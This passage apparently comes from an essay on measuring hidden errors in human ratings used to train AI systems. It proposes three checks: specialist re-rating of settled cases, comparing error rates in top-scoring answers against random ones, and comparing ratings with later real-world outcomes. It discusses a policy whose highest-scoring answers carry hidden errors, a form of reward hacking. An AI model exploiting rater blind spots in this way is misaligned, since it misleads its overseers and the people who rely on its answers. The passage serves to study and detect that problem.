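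A second method is to have specialists rejudge answers whose ratings the lab considers settled, with no time limit, full logs and any tools they need. The sample has to include cases in which all the raters agreed, since a shared error causes no disagreement. If 5% of the settled ratings were wrong, specialists checking 300 cases would find about 15 errors, enough to put the rate between 3% and 8%. But if the rate were 0.5%, they would have about a one in five chance of finding none.

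A lab could learn more by also re-rating the answers that scored highest among many candidates. If hidden errors don't affect ratings, they should be about as common in these answers as in random ones. If answers with hidden errors always score highest, the error rate will rise sharply, from 5% to 56% in the earlier example with 16 candidates. The ratio between the two rates would show which column of the earlier table is closest to the truth. A lab could make this comparison without a theory of what the policy is optimizing for, and could repeat it each time it changed its raters, rubrics or AI judges.

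Unlimited time doesn't help raters when the facts they need aren't available yet. For these cases, a lab could store the ratings and compare them with what happened months or years later. It could check, for instance, whether forecasts that sounded confident came true less often than cautious ones with the same rating. If so, raters were giving too much credit for confidence, even if they were all experts and all agreed.

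Outcomes arrive slowly, and they are noisy because patients can recover after bad advice and good plans can fail. The lab would need many cases, and by the time it had them, the policy that produced the answers would be out of date. It could get results sooner by using past events whose outcomes the raters don't know, such as old medical cases with the final diagnosis removed. The outcomes must also be absent from the policy's training data, which is hard to guarantee when that data includes much of the internet.
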